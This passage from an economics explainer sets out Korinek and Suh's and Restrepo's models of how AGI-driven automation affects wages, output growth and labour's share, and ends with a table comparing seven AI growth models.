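Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, all work is automated and wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives figures for these cases. Output grows by about 2% a year without AGI, and full automation arrives within 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario. Both cases assume a pace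 of automation based on past growth in computing.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies what happens after that point and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. The model assumes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the amount of computing available keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which people value but the economy can grow without. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary.

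Restrepo shows that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If any of it were left entirely to people, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would become so valuable that using computers for it would be worthwhile. People may keep some supplementary work, but only because its value is too low to justify the computing power.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

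A × (computing + human labour measured in computing),

where A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker counts for as much computing as it would take to replicate that person's most demanding work. Human labour and computing now simply add up, so output can grow as fast as computing does even if the human workforce never grows.

Suppose an economy has 100 million workers, a unit of computing does the same work as one worker, and each produces $60,000 a year. With 100 million units of computing, annual output is $12 trillion, and workers receive half. With ten billion units, output is $606 trillion. Workers still earn $60,000 each, but their share is 1%. Labour's share of income can therefore fall towards zero without wages falling.

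Restrepo also proves that total wages are never lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. This result covers only the total, and workers in some occupations can still lose. The baseline is also an economy with no computing at all. In the table above, the wage after full automation equals what people earned with no machines, which is consistent with the theorem but 84% below the peak wage. Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's because wages in a largely automated economy could collapse without total wages falling below the level Restrepo guarantees.

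The guarantee can fail if production needs other scarce resources. A farm in the zone without AGI would have to compete for land with data centres and solar plants. Wages and rents together would still be at least as high as before, but landowners could gain at the expense of workers. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

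How smoothly wages change depends on whether computing power or capable algorithms are scarce. If AI can already do a task but computing is too expensive, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut pay for the people whose work it automates. Most office jobs currently seem closer to the second case, since existing chips could run tens of millions of frontier agents but no model has met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

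If AI also does the research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Bloom and colleagues' value of 3.1 for the whole economy, if computing grew 20% a year, output would grow about 26% a year. Growth is very fast but doesn't explode, because Restrepo assumes that computing grows at a constant rate however rich the economy becomes. In GATE and in Epoch AI's chip economy, a richer economy builds chips faster, so growth can accelerate.

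Restrepo's limit may be some way off. By the paper's estimates, a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at least 8 × 10^24. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 can perform at most about 2 × 10^22, one four-hundredth of that low estimate. If chip capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, it would match the low estimate in a little over six years and the high one in more than 13. The limit could come much sooner if AI workers need less computation than a brain, as present language models do.

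### The models side by side

| Model | How it represents AI labour | Quantity it needs | Growth it implies | Assumption critics reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | A cost saving on some tasks | Share of tasks affected, and the saving on each after checking and corrections | Less than 0.07 points a year for ten years | AI's effects stay small and close to those of early chatbots |
| Aghion and colleagues | Machines that take over more tasks each year | Fraction of remaining tasks automated each year | Steady while people keep some essential tasks, explosive if they keep none | AI can take over every essential task |
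| Jones and Tonetti | The same, with research that speeds up automation | Past automation rates, and the elasticity between tasks | 2.5% a year by 2075, or almost 10% by 2040 | AI automates work no faster than earlier machines did |
| Epoch AI, copying | Copies of one model, which more training makes more efficient | Computing for training and inference, and the trade-off between them | Accelerating until the trade-off breaks down | Twice the copies do twice the useful work |
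| *GATE* | Digital workers that run on effective compute | Compute needed to learn and perform each task | Depends on the user's inputs, and can accelerate | Compute alone determines which tasks AI can do |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines that do ever more complex tasks | Complexity of the hardest work people do | About 2% a year without AGI, faster with it | Human work has an upper limit that machines will reach |
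| Restrepo | Computing that can replace any worker at a cost | Computing needed to replicate each kind of work | As fast as computing, or faster if AI does research | Computing grows at a steady rate, however rich the economy becomes |
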